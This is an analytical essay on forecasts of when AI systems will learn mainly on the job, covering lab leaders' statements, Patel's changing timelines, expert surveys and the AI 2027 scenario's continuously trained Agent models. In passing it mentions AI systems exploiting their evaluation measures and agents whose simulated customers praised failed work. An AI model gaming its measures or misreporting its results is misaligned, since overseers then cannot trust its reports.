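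Amodei's best evidence comes from coding, where he rarely hears users complain that the model doesn't know their code. Patel objected that coding is unusual, because a codebase is a written record of what earlier programmers learned. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model had picked up from its context what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Both points seem right, so Amodei's approach will probably work best in jobs that leave a thorough written record. It would probably help less in the laboratory from Patel's other example, where the biologists' skill at reading a dot on a slide may not be written down anywhere.

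Amodei treats continual learning, meaning a single model that keeps learning at work, as a separate project. He saw "a good chance" that Anthropic would solve it within a year or two but doubted that it was necessary. In August 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he had said there was "some evidence" that the problem was easier than it seemed. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that leaving continual learning out might be a way to make AI safe. If governments agreed to leave it out, event B would not happen however good the technology became.

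His estimate also predates two developments, one that could bring the date forward and one that could delay it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that companies must therefore improve their models more slowly. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

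Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas made a bolder prediction on the No Priors podcast. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), he said continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. This wording doesn't specify what task the model must learn, how well it must learn it, or who must be satisfied. Some people would accept a good memory feature, while others would require at least event A.

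Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), expects a longer wait. In November 2025, Patel asked him when a system would learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. Because the question covered two achievements, he may expect event A somewhat earlier than that.

Sutskever thinks that present methods will go some distance and then "peter out", because models generalise much worse than people do. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and walk so readily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people for them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each move, and suggests that people have a reliable sense of how well they are doing. This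 is a fair argument that event A is possible, since people already learn this way, but it gives little basis for a date, because nobody knows how hard the method will be to find. Sutskever added that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the task harder.

Sutskever compares the system he has in mind to a brilliant, keen 15-year-old who knows little. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after release. If such a system gained most of its skill on the job, event B could follow soon after event A. Patel suggested that the first company with such a learner could put a copy in every job and collect all the gains. Sutskever called the argument valid, but he expects companies to specialise because a rival would not want to pay to learn what another firm's AI had already mastered.

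Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had left the company by the time he spoke to Patel in October 2025. He predicted a "decade of agents" in reply to talk of a "year of agents". He argued that agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix. Continual learning is only one of them, so he could expect it sooner. He said he reached his estimate by averaging his impressions from about 15 years in the field. Fortune (2025) reported that he considered his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

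His opinion of agents soon improved. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 Karpathy concluded that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In May he joined Anthropic's team for pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). But better coding agents are not necessarily better learners, so his change of mind gives no new date for event A.

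### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given dates for AGI while describing continual learning as an unsolved part of it. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". A month later, Gaurav (2026) reported from a summit in India that Hassabis had described current models as largely "frozen" after training. In the spring he said that "one or 2 things" might still be missing, and the newsletter The AI Corner listed continual learning first among what remained.

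Over the same year, Hassabis moved his date for AGI closer. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June he expected it in three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) puts the new date at 2028 or 2029 and adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

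Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Since people learn their jobs from experience, his AGI forecast implies event A by the same date. However, according to 澎湃新闻, the latest revision is based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Better drug design is a reason to expect more from AI in science, but it is weak evidence that a model will soon learn a job as a new employee does.

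Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked more about memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reported that in August 2025 he presented memory as the main advance planned for GPT-6, which would remember a user's preferences, habits and tone of voice. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reported that by December he was predicting "infinite, perfect memory" as the next breakthrough, and that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026. Memory of this kind need not involve learning from deployment, because an assistant could recall every detail of a user's life without getting better at its work.

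Altman made a prediction closer to event A in January 2026. According to Longport, he predicted that models would learn new skills faster than people, from a single explanation or even by themselves. A model that could do this across white-collar work would more than satisfy event A, but Longport gives no year for when this would happen.

Continual learning may have a higher priority at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly called continual learning central to its research. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record, and a research priority is not a forecast of when AI will learn mainly from deployment.

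### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the fullest argument for something like event B in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and inventions. In their view, a fixed procedure for making artificial data won't solve this, because a model soon outgrows it. An agent's own experience can keep pace with the agent, because a stronger agent tries harder things and gets new results to learn from. They conclude that experience will become the "dominant medium of improvement" and will eventually dwarf human data.

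Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs that human mathematicians had written, then used reinforcement learning and a program that checks proofs to generate 100 million more.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years. They would also base rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results, profits or a patient's resting heart rate. At present a person usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. A second network would choose the signals that fit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and it would adjust the mixture over time according to the user's satisfaction.

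This would solve some of the problems that Meta and Kongsilp had with users' verdicts. For example, a reward based on the shop's database would have caught the failures for which Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the agent. The proposal is less useful where nobody measures the outcome or where it takes years to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials that can't finish overnight, and that such delays may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. The delays would also slow event B.

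"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls the transition to AI that learns mainly from experience "imminent" and suggests that it may already have started. It gives no year. Its sketch of the field's history plots the share of effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning, but that share could rise for years before experience supplied most of the gain in capability.

Even if Silver and Sutton are right, event B might not happen. Their definition of "experience" includes practice in the laboratory. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, for example, would count as lab training under the draft question on event B because AlphaProof had no users. They also count adaptation within a model's context as learning. If developers trained their models mainly in simulated offices and then released them with fixed weights, experience would be the main source of improvement, as Silver and Sutton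 predict, but event B would not have happened.

Sutton has since made an argument that bears more directly on deployment. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If that is true, training in the laboratory will always leave out something that an agent can learn only in use. Silver also has a new company, whose stated goal is a superintelligence that never stops learning.

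Amodei gave a partial reply when Patel put a version of Sutton's views to him. He argued that practice environments don't have to cover every situation, so long as they are varied enough for the model to generalise. He recalled that GPT-1, which trained on a narrow body of fiction, generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to pick up patterns it had never seen. He expects generalisation from reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as developers add more kinds of task.

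Much of the disagreement about event B is therefore over how well skills from simulated work carry over to real work. Cursor trains on both, and it credited the improvement in Composer 2.5 to changes in its lab training. This is evidence from only one product, but it fits Amodei's view better than Sutton's.

Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas that already exist. Even if it were completely cured, event A might still be some way off. The post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that researchers in the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that people are still better than AI at continual learning.

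### Whether to trust insiders

People at AI companies see results before anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them. In September 2026 Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had much more capable models coming soon and asked the public to "take our word for it". Transformer reported that after Amodei's and Douglas's remarks on continual learning, some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others didn't. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about the principle behind human learning but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

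A company's private results are a good guide to its next model or two, because it may already have trained them. They seem to be a much weaker guide to event A. Within three months of each other, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years and Amodei said 1 to 3. They differ partly in definition, since Amodei would accept a model that learns within its context, while Sutskever is looking for a new principle. But if any laboratory had decisive evidence, at least one of them evidently hadn't seen it.

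Amodei made a good forecast in 2023, when he told Patel that within three years AI would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he was disappointed because he had assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work. If its terms were loose enough, a forecast of event A could also come true without the effects people expected.

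People who use a technology every day can also misjudge it. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous, and estimated an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. He may well be right, given the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025, but the programmers in the study were also sure of their gains.

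The financial stakes are large. In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Fortune reported that its seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each. Sutskever told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion, and the company had been seeking more at a valuation of $32 billion. The remarks attributed to Liang were addressed to investors, and Sutton and Javed were speaking on a venture-capital firm's podcast.

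Financial interest seems to push each founder towards a forecast that suits his own company, which isn't always an early date. Amodei sells large language models and thinks the existing approach may be enough. Sutskever offers investors a different approach and expects the existing one to stall. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has founded a company to work on the rest.

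They may have chosen their companies because of their beliefs. Amodei told Patel that he still holds his 2017 hypothesis that a few ingredients, such as computing power and data, matter far more than clever techniques. Sutton published one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning in 1988. Commitments this old are probably sincere, but they make contrary evidence harder to notice. In OpenAI's early years, researchers put a lot of work into agents that played games, which Karpathy told Patel he now considers a misstep. He said his own project there, an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse, was "way too early" because it needed language models that did not yet exist. The goal was sound, but people at the centre of the field misjudged the timing by years.

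Selection affects both who works at these companies and which of their forecasts the public hears. Enthusiasts are more likely to join an AI company. Karpathy joined Anthropic four months after he announced his new respect for coding agents, though that is only one case. gu-log quotes someone who called Douglas's sentence the most consequential statement from inside the labs since Amodei's claims about AGI. Pessimistic forecasts can spread just as fast. After Karpathy's interview, Fortune quoted a chief executive who thought that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Insiders with moderate or uncertain views probably get less attention.

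Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Hassabis had little to gain by telling a summit that current models, including his own company's, can't learn from experience after release. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. It could reduce Anthropic's sales, but Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of hype and of seeking regulation that would protect it.

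Anthropic's spending is another check on Amodei's forecast. He expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems as able as Nobel laureates, perhaps within a year or two. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power in that case. Amodei replied that revenue might lag behind the technology by one to five years, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from the end of 2027 and demand came a year late. His caution is compatible with confidence in the technology, but it is harder to reconcile with an early arrival of event A, because an AI that could learn any office job as well as a new employee should find customers quickly.

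## Estimates from outside forecasters and surveys

Few people outside the laboratories have published dates for event A, and Patel's is the best known. In his June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a median of 2032, saying he would take a 50/50 bet on that year. He has since brought his expectations forward, though not because models have started learning on the job.

### Patel's case in June 2025

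Patel had spent more than 100 hours building small tools out of language models for his podcast. He asked the models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though models should do well at short tasks that consist entirely of language. He was more bothered that the results didn't improve. He could reword the prompt, but he couldn't give a model a general comment and have it act on that comment in later work, as an editor would. His human editors had improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone having to build a practice environment for each part of their job.

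Patel compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. He thinks no pupil will manage it, however good the instructions get. Users of language models are in the same position as that teacher because they can pass on only written instructions from one session to the next.

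Patel conceded that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, it began to suggest good ones, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned about his style. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the optimisation.

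The saxophone analogy suits some jobs better than others. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that nobody can put fully into words, but much of what an office worker learns, such as which client hates phone calls, fits easily into a note. The pupils in the analogy are also beginners, whereas a language model has read about almost every occupation. It is more like an experienced musician with an unfamiliar instrument, who would get more out of the notes. Patel may still be unable to write down what he wants in matters of taste, such as which clips he likes.

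Patel gave less support for his date than for his diagnosis. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, so he didn't expect it within a few years. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed to him long enough for somebody to find a way. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would drop after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing their training computation more than fourfold a year. If event A had not happened by the early 2030s, it might therefore take much longer, and Patel mentioned a relatively normal world lasting into the 2040s.

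### How his forecast changed

| Date of statement | What Patel expected | When | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 (50% chance) | A |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | After "another 5 to 10 years" | A |
| June 2026 | AI improves mainly through deployment | End of 2027 (a sketch, with no probability) | B |
| November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | A, by implication |

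Patel's forecast hardly changed in December. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. That means late 2030 to late 2035 if he was counting from the post, or 2031 to 2036 if he was counting from the first release. Both ranges include 2032.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel's June 2026 essay, describes how continual learning might look at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a week, and if it gets a thumbs up, the developer trains the base model on what it learned, which benefits every other user. By then, he wrote, models would improve mainly through this experience and not through training before release. That is event B, several years before his December range for event A. The two forecasts are compatible because event B doesn't depend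 on event A. But Patel was describing what might happen, so the end of 2027 may not be his median.

In November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Experts have to be able to learn from new projects, so the forecast implies event A by the same date. Yet eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

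In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that companies could first automate AI research and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from experience, because the researchers would themselves lack learning abilities that children have. He changed his mind because AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, even though it had shown little ability to pose deep questions of its own. He argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and broad knowledge as mathematics, because a company only needs to know that a new method works. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

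In June 2025, a commenter on the original post who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had made a similar argument to him. The commenter gave event A a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and expected automated research to compress years of work into months, so that an invention that seemed to belong in 2032 would arrive within the year.

Automated researchers may not make quick progress on this problem. Patel argued in June 2026 that AI improves fastest where thousands of copies can attempt an identical task and check the result immediately. A proper trial of on-the-job learning takes months. When a critic, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the difficulty in AI research lies in finding measures that a system can't exploit, Patel suggested substitute measures, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. He pointed out that the transformer, the design behind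 today's language models, began as a translation method and turned out to work for many other things. A method that learned games quickly might also carry over to office work, although most office work has no equivalent of a game's score.

### The replies, and his answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives some support to Amodei's answer to Patel that a long enough context could hold six months of work. It estimates that context lengths are growing by a factor of 30 each year and describes very long contexts as "an angle of attack on continual learning". At that rate, it would take just under a year to go from a context of a million tokens to the 26 million that six months of work might require. However, most of that growth may have come in a burst before the lull that Patel pointed out to Amodei. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts will be slow and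 expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

Patel gave a fuller answer in June 2026. He took Amodei's explanation for the drop in quality on long inputs as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. He also objected to the way a context stores information. In Llama 3, each token in the context takes up about 35 million times as much storage as each token of training data in the weights. He argued that people compress what they learn into intuitions, which helps them generalise. Whatever a model learns in one user's context is also unavailable to other users.

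That last objection matters a great deal for event B but much less for event A, because an AI video editor could keep its context for as long as it did the job. Only the objection about quality could rule out this route to event A, and developers can test that objection by training on longer inputs.

Other critics blame the tools or the person using them. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, calls the problem a "Skill Issue" and thinks the limits Patel ran into exist only for people who aren't making full use of the technology. Greenblatt, commenting on the June 2025 post, thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough for the podcast tasks, but no company had made this an easy-to-use feature.

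Patel answers that a job contains hundreds of small tasks, which differ between firms and from day to day, so building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he also argued that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if all it can do is write files for its next session. He compared this to saxophone pupils who each leave notes for the next, and said that even an infinite line of them would never produce one who could play well at the first attempt.

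An AI that built its own training pipelines would remove most of the cost. In June 2025, Patel thought this sounded "really hard". A year later he took the idea more seriously, calling it "dreaming". The AI would build a simulation of its user's work, practise in it and update its weights. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent. This game-playing system would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours to learn an unfamiliar Atari game. It does this by playing dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Patel calls the idea speculative, since an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game.

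The AI companies are betting on broader training. Patel describes their reasoning as follows. A model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to cope with anything. It may need a million times as much data as a person, but the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel replies that tasks must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt them from the same starting point. Programming qualifies because a developer can copy the code a thousand times. Shopping on Amazon doesn't, because Amazon would block the bots. Lawsuits and election campaigns don't qualify either, because each takes months and happens only once, and it is hard to tell which decision mattered.

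Patel's evidence for this is slow progress in computer use, which seems a weak example given the rapid gains Amodei described. Patel also expects copies of popular websites and applications to solve much of the problem. His argument is more convincing for lawsuits and businesses, which nobody can copy.

Patel's second argument is based on how the companies spend their money. In December 2025, he pointed out that they were paying to teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things at work. One counterargument is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on firm-specific knowledge. Even so, the spending is weak evidence about dates, because a company that thought event A was three years away would still want to sell a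 model this year that could use a spreadsheet.

Greenblatt disagreed with Patel about how big the obstacle is. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He also thinks AI systems do this less well, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but that they are improving at both. If he is right, event A doesn't require the kind of new principle Sutskever is looking for. Their dates were still close, since Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was also roughly 2032.

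Patel later moved towards this view. By June 2026 he no longer thought model design was the main bottleneck, and he favoured on-policy self-distillation, the kind of method Shenfeld and colleagues tested. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, provided that recent techniques scale. That condition may be hard to meet, since the self-distilled models Wang and colleagues tested lost their early gains within four subjects. In Patel's picture of 2027, the base model absorbs a new batch of lessons every week, or 52 in a year.

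Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that any of this is a bottleneck. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for AI's current path, and that when somebody solves it, the result will be a new type of AI. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* adds that frequent releases will "feel like continual learning" for the next few years, although the models won't be learning from their own failures. Even if Lambert is right, event A need not be any nearer or further away.

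### A test that includes memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough numerical counterpart to Patel's complaint. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on intelligence tests, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. One of them is long-term memory storage, which has three parts.

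| Part of memory storage | Share of total score | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4% | Format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week | 0% | 0% |
| Meaningful | 3% | Summarise the ending of a draft novel from the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Verbatim | 3% | Repeat an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |

The overall score rose from 27% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Because a model could reach 90% overall with a zero in memory storage, forecasters can't use the trend in overall scores to predict when memory will improve.

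Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the parts instead of adding them, so one very low part pulls down the whole. For example, on memory retrieval GPT-5 got 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts, which gives an ordinary average of 33.5 but a geometric mean of 0.1.

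For event A, the choice of tests is a bigger problem than the weights. An assistant with a good filing system could remember the address, the novel and the balance sheet without getting better at its job. The test closest to learning from experience is in another category, reasoning, where the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers. That test counts for only 1% of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

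There don't seem to be published scores for newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zeros are more than a year old, and OpenAI has made memory a priority since then. Anyone can run the tests by hand, so it would not be hard to check whether current models still score zero.

### Panels on broader milestones

Most forecasts from outside the laboratories concern a much larger milestone than learning on the job. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median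 superforecaster in 2047.

The word "every" means that the slowest occupation decides these dates, so they don't show that Patel's 2032 was 15 years or more too optimistic. The draft question on event A needs only four occupations out of five, and it compares the AI with new hires, not with the top tenth of the profession. A forecaster could answer 2047 for every occupation either by expecting event A in 2032 and the last occupations 15 years later, or by expecting event A in 2045 and the rest two years later.

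The medians also do not set a latest date for event A. AI could pass the panel's milestone while still learning slowly at work if laboratory training made models good enough from their first day.

The panel's answers also assume that the milestone comes this century, which can make them too early. If an expert gives it a 70% chance of happening by 2100 and answers 2050 on the assumption that it does, the expert's actual probability of it happening by 2050 is half of 70%, or 35%, so the true median is later. On the other hand, the panel answered before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind in the autumn, and some of its members may have changed theirs too.

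Individual forecasters are just as hard to compare. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The 13-year gap is partly due to the difference in milestones. Asked about the same milestone, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, which neither considered a huge difference.

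Erdil made a smaller prediction that is closer to event A. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store. People learn a new game by playing it, so this could be a fair test of learning from experience if the AI were allowed only as many hours of play as a person needs. Without that limit, a model could pass by practising every game in advance.

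## What AI 2027 assumed about continuous training

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and builds superintelligence by December 2027, the same year Kokotajlo gave in his debate with Erdil. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors include Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster. They published the scenario on April 3, 2025, through their organisation, the AI Futures Project.

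In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain has a model in January 2027 called Agent-2 that never really finishes training. Agent-2 sounds like the AI Patel wanted, which keeps learning at work, except that OpenBrain doesn't release it, and what it learns comes from inside the company or from people OpenBrain pays.

The date was the group's most likely year, not its median. In an early 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland recalled that when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his own was about 2031.

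### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

| Model | Date in the story | How its training continues | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Frequent additions and partial retraining | OpenBrain, then the public from early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | New weights every day | OpenBrain |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Nearly continuous reinforcement learning, plus a long-term memory | OpenBrain, with a smaller public version from July |
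| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Constant practice in simulated companies, with some real AI research | OpenBrain |

Agent-1's training already has no clear end. If the model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in the obscure ones. To help the model fit into offices, the company writes a curriculum on Slack, a workplace chat program that a new employee would pick up in the first week. Patel later took lessons of this kind as a sign that developers didn't expect their models to learn on the job.

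In AI 2027, Agent-2 trains each day on data that the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain filters its synthetic data for quality and gives the model almost constant reinforcement learning on video games, coding problems and research tasks. It also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. AI 2027 estimates that this costs about $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or 40 million hours of recorded work. A million customers who each used a model for ten minutes a day would produce about 60 million hours a year, though few of their sessions would show a long task from start to finish.

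AI 2027 assumed that Agent-2 would be updated every day. Cursor has already updated Composer more often than that, every five hours, but each Agent-2 update is larger. By March 2027 in the scenario, three huge datacentres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data and two more update the weights.

Agent-3 learns from its own output by a method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets the model think for longer, use tools or consult other copies. It keeps only the best answers, trains the model to produce them directly, and repeats the process with the improved model. Shenfeld and colleagues use a similar method, but their teacher model is given a demonstration instead of more time to think.

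This approach has worked for years in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. *AI 2027* assumes that by early 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work. That is a large assumption, since Kongsilp's small models got worse when they judged their own attempts, although far stronger models might not.

Agent-3 also has a long-term memory, which stores lists of numbers instead of text. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others are shared by all the agents working for one person or company, or in one occupation. This is the closest the story comes to an employee getting to know a firm. The memory would help with event A, whose draft question counts saved notes, but it isn't deployment learning because it doesn't change the weights.

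By June, OpenBrain is so short of computing power that it puts off new giant training runs and continues with reinforcement learning. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and learns mainly by working in huge simulated companies made up of its own copies, while other copies grade the work.

### Lab data and customers' data

| Source of training data | Where it appears | Deployment data? |
|---|---|---|
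| Output of earlier versions | Agent-2 and Agent-3 | No |
| Recordings of paid workers | Agent-2 | No |
| Games, coding problems and research exercises | Agent-2 and Agent-3 | No |
| Real AI research at OpenBrain | Agent-4 | Only if internal use counts |
| Customers' sessions | Not mentioned for any of the four models | Yes |

The draft question on event B counts only real users' work with released models, which excludes OpenBrain's own researchers. In the story, OpenBrain also defines deployment as external use, so although it has promised to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, the government learns nothing about Agent-3. Even if internal use did count, real research tasks would be a small part of Agent-4's training, which happens mostly in simulations.

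*AI 2027* calls Agent-2 "effectively 'online learning'", which is fair if the term only means that the weights keep changing. Agent-2 fits less well with the stricter definition in the survey *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, which requires an effective continual learner to get lasting updates during deployment, learn new abilities from them efficiently and not forget the old ones. Agent-2's updates last, but they happen before any release. They also take five datacentres and $4 billion of recordings, which doesn't suggest efficient learning.

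AI 2027 doesn't explain how OpenBrain prevents forgetting. Wang and colleagues' self-distilled models forgot quickly, so it's a big assumption that OpenBrain could update a model daily for months without it forgetting. However, preventing forgetting would be easier for OpenBrain than for a developer that learned from customers, because OpenBrain could keep all its old practice material and mix it into later training.

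The story does imply event A by December 2027. By then OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including learning a job. The order of events matters more than the date. Agent-3 automates coding in March, but AI begins to close the gap with human learning only in September, when Agent-4 still uses computing power about 4,000 times less efficiently than the brain. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore assume that automated researchers will invent efficient learning and don't need it first. Patel at first dismissed this order of events.

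Event B doesn't happen in the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and their descriptions of training leave customers' data almost no role in that progress.

### The forecast behind the story

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with forecasters from FutureSearch to estimate when the first big milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

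The first method extends a trend METR measured in AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025, the best model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 working years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

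Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each is an 80,000-fold increase, or a little over 16 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic's median doubling time was 4.5 months. At that constant rate, 16.3 doublings take 73 months, until spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 16.3 doublings take 37 months, until spring 2028, and even an infinite number would take 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45% chance and left 10% for a slowdown. The full model also adjusts for cost and speed, for how far companies' unreleased models are ahead, and for AI's own help with research.

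The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks that people had attempted for up to eight hours. An extrapolation suggested that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI would need to become a superhuman coder.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
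|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
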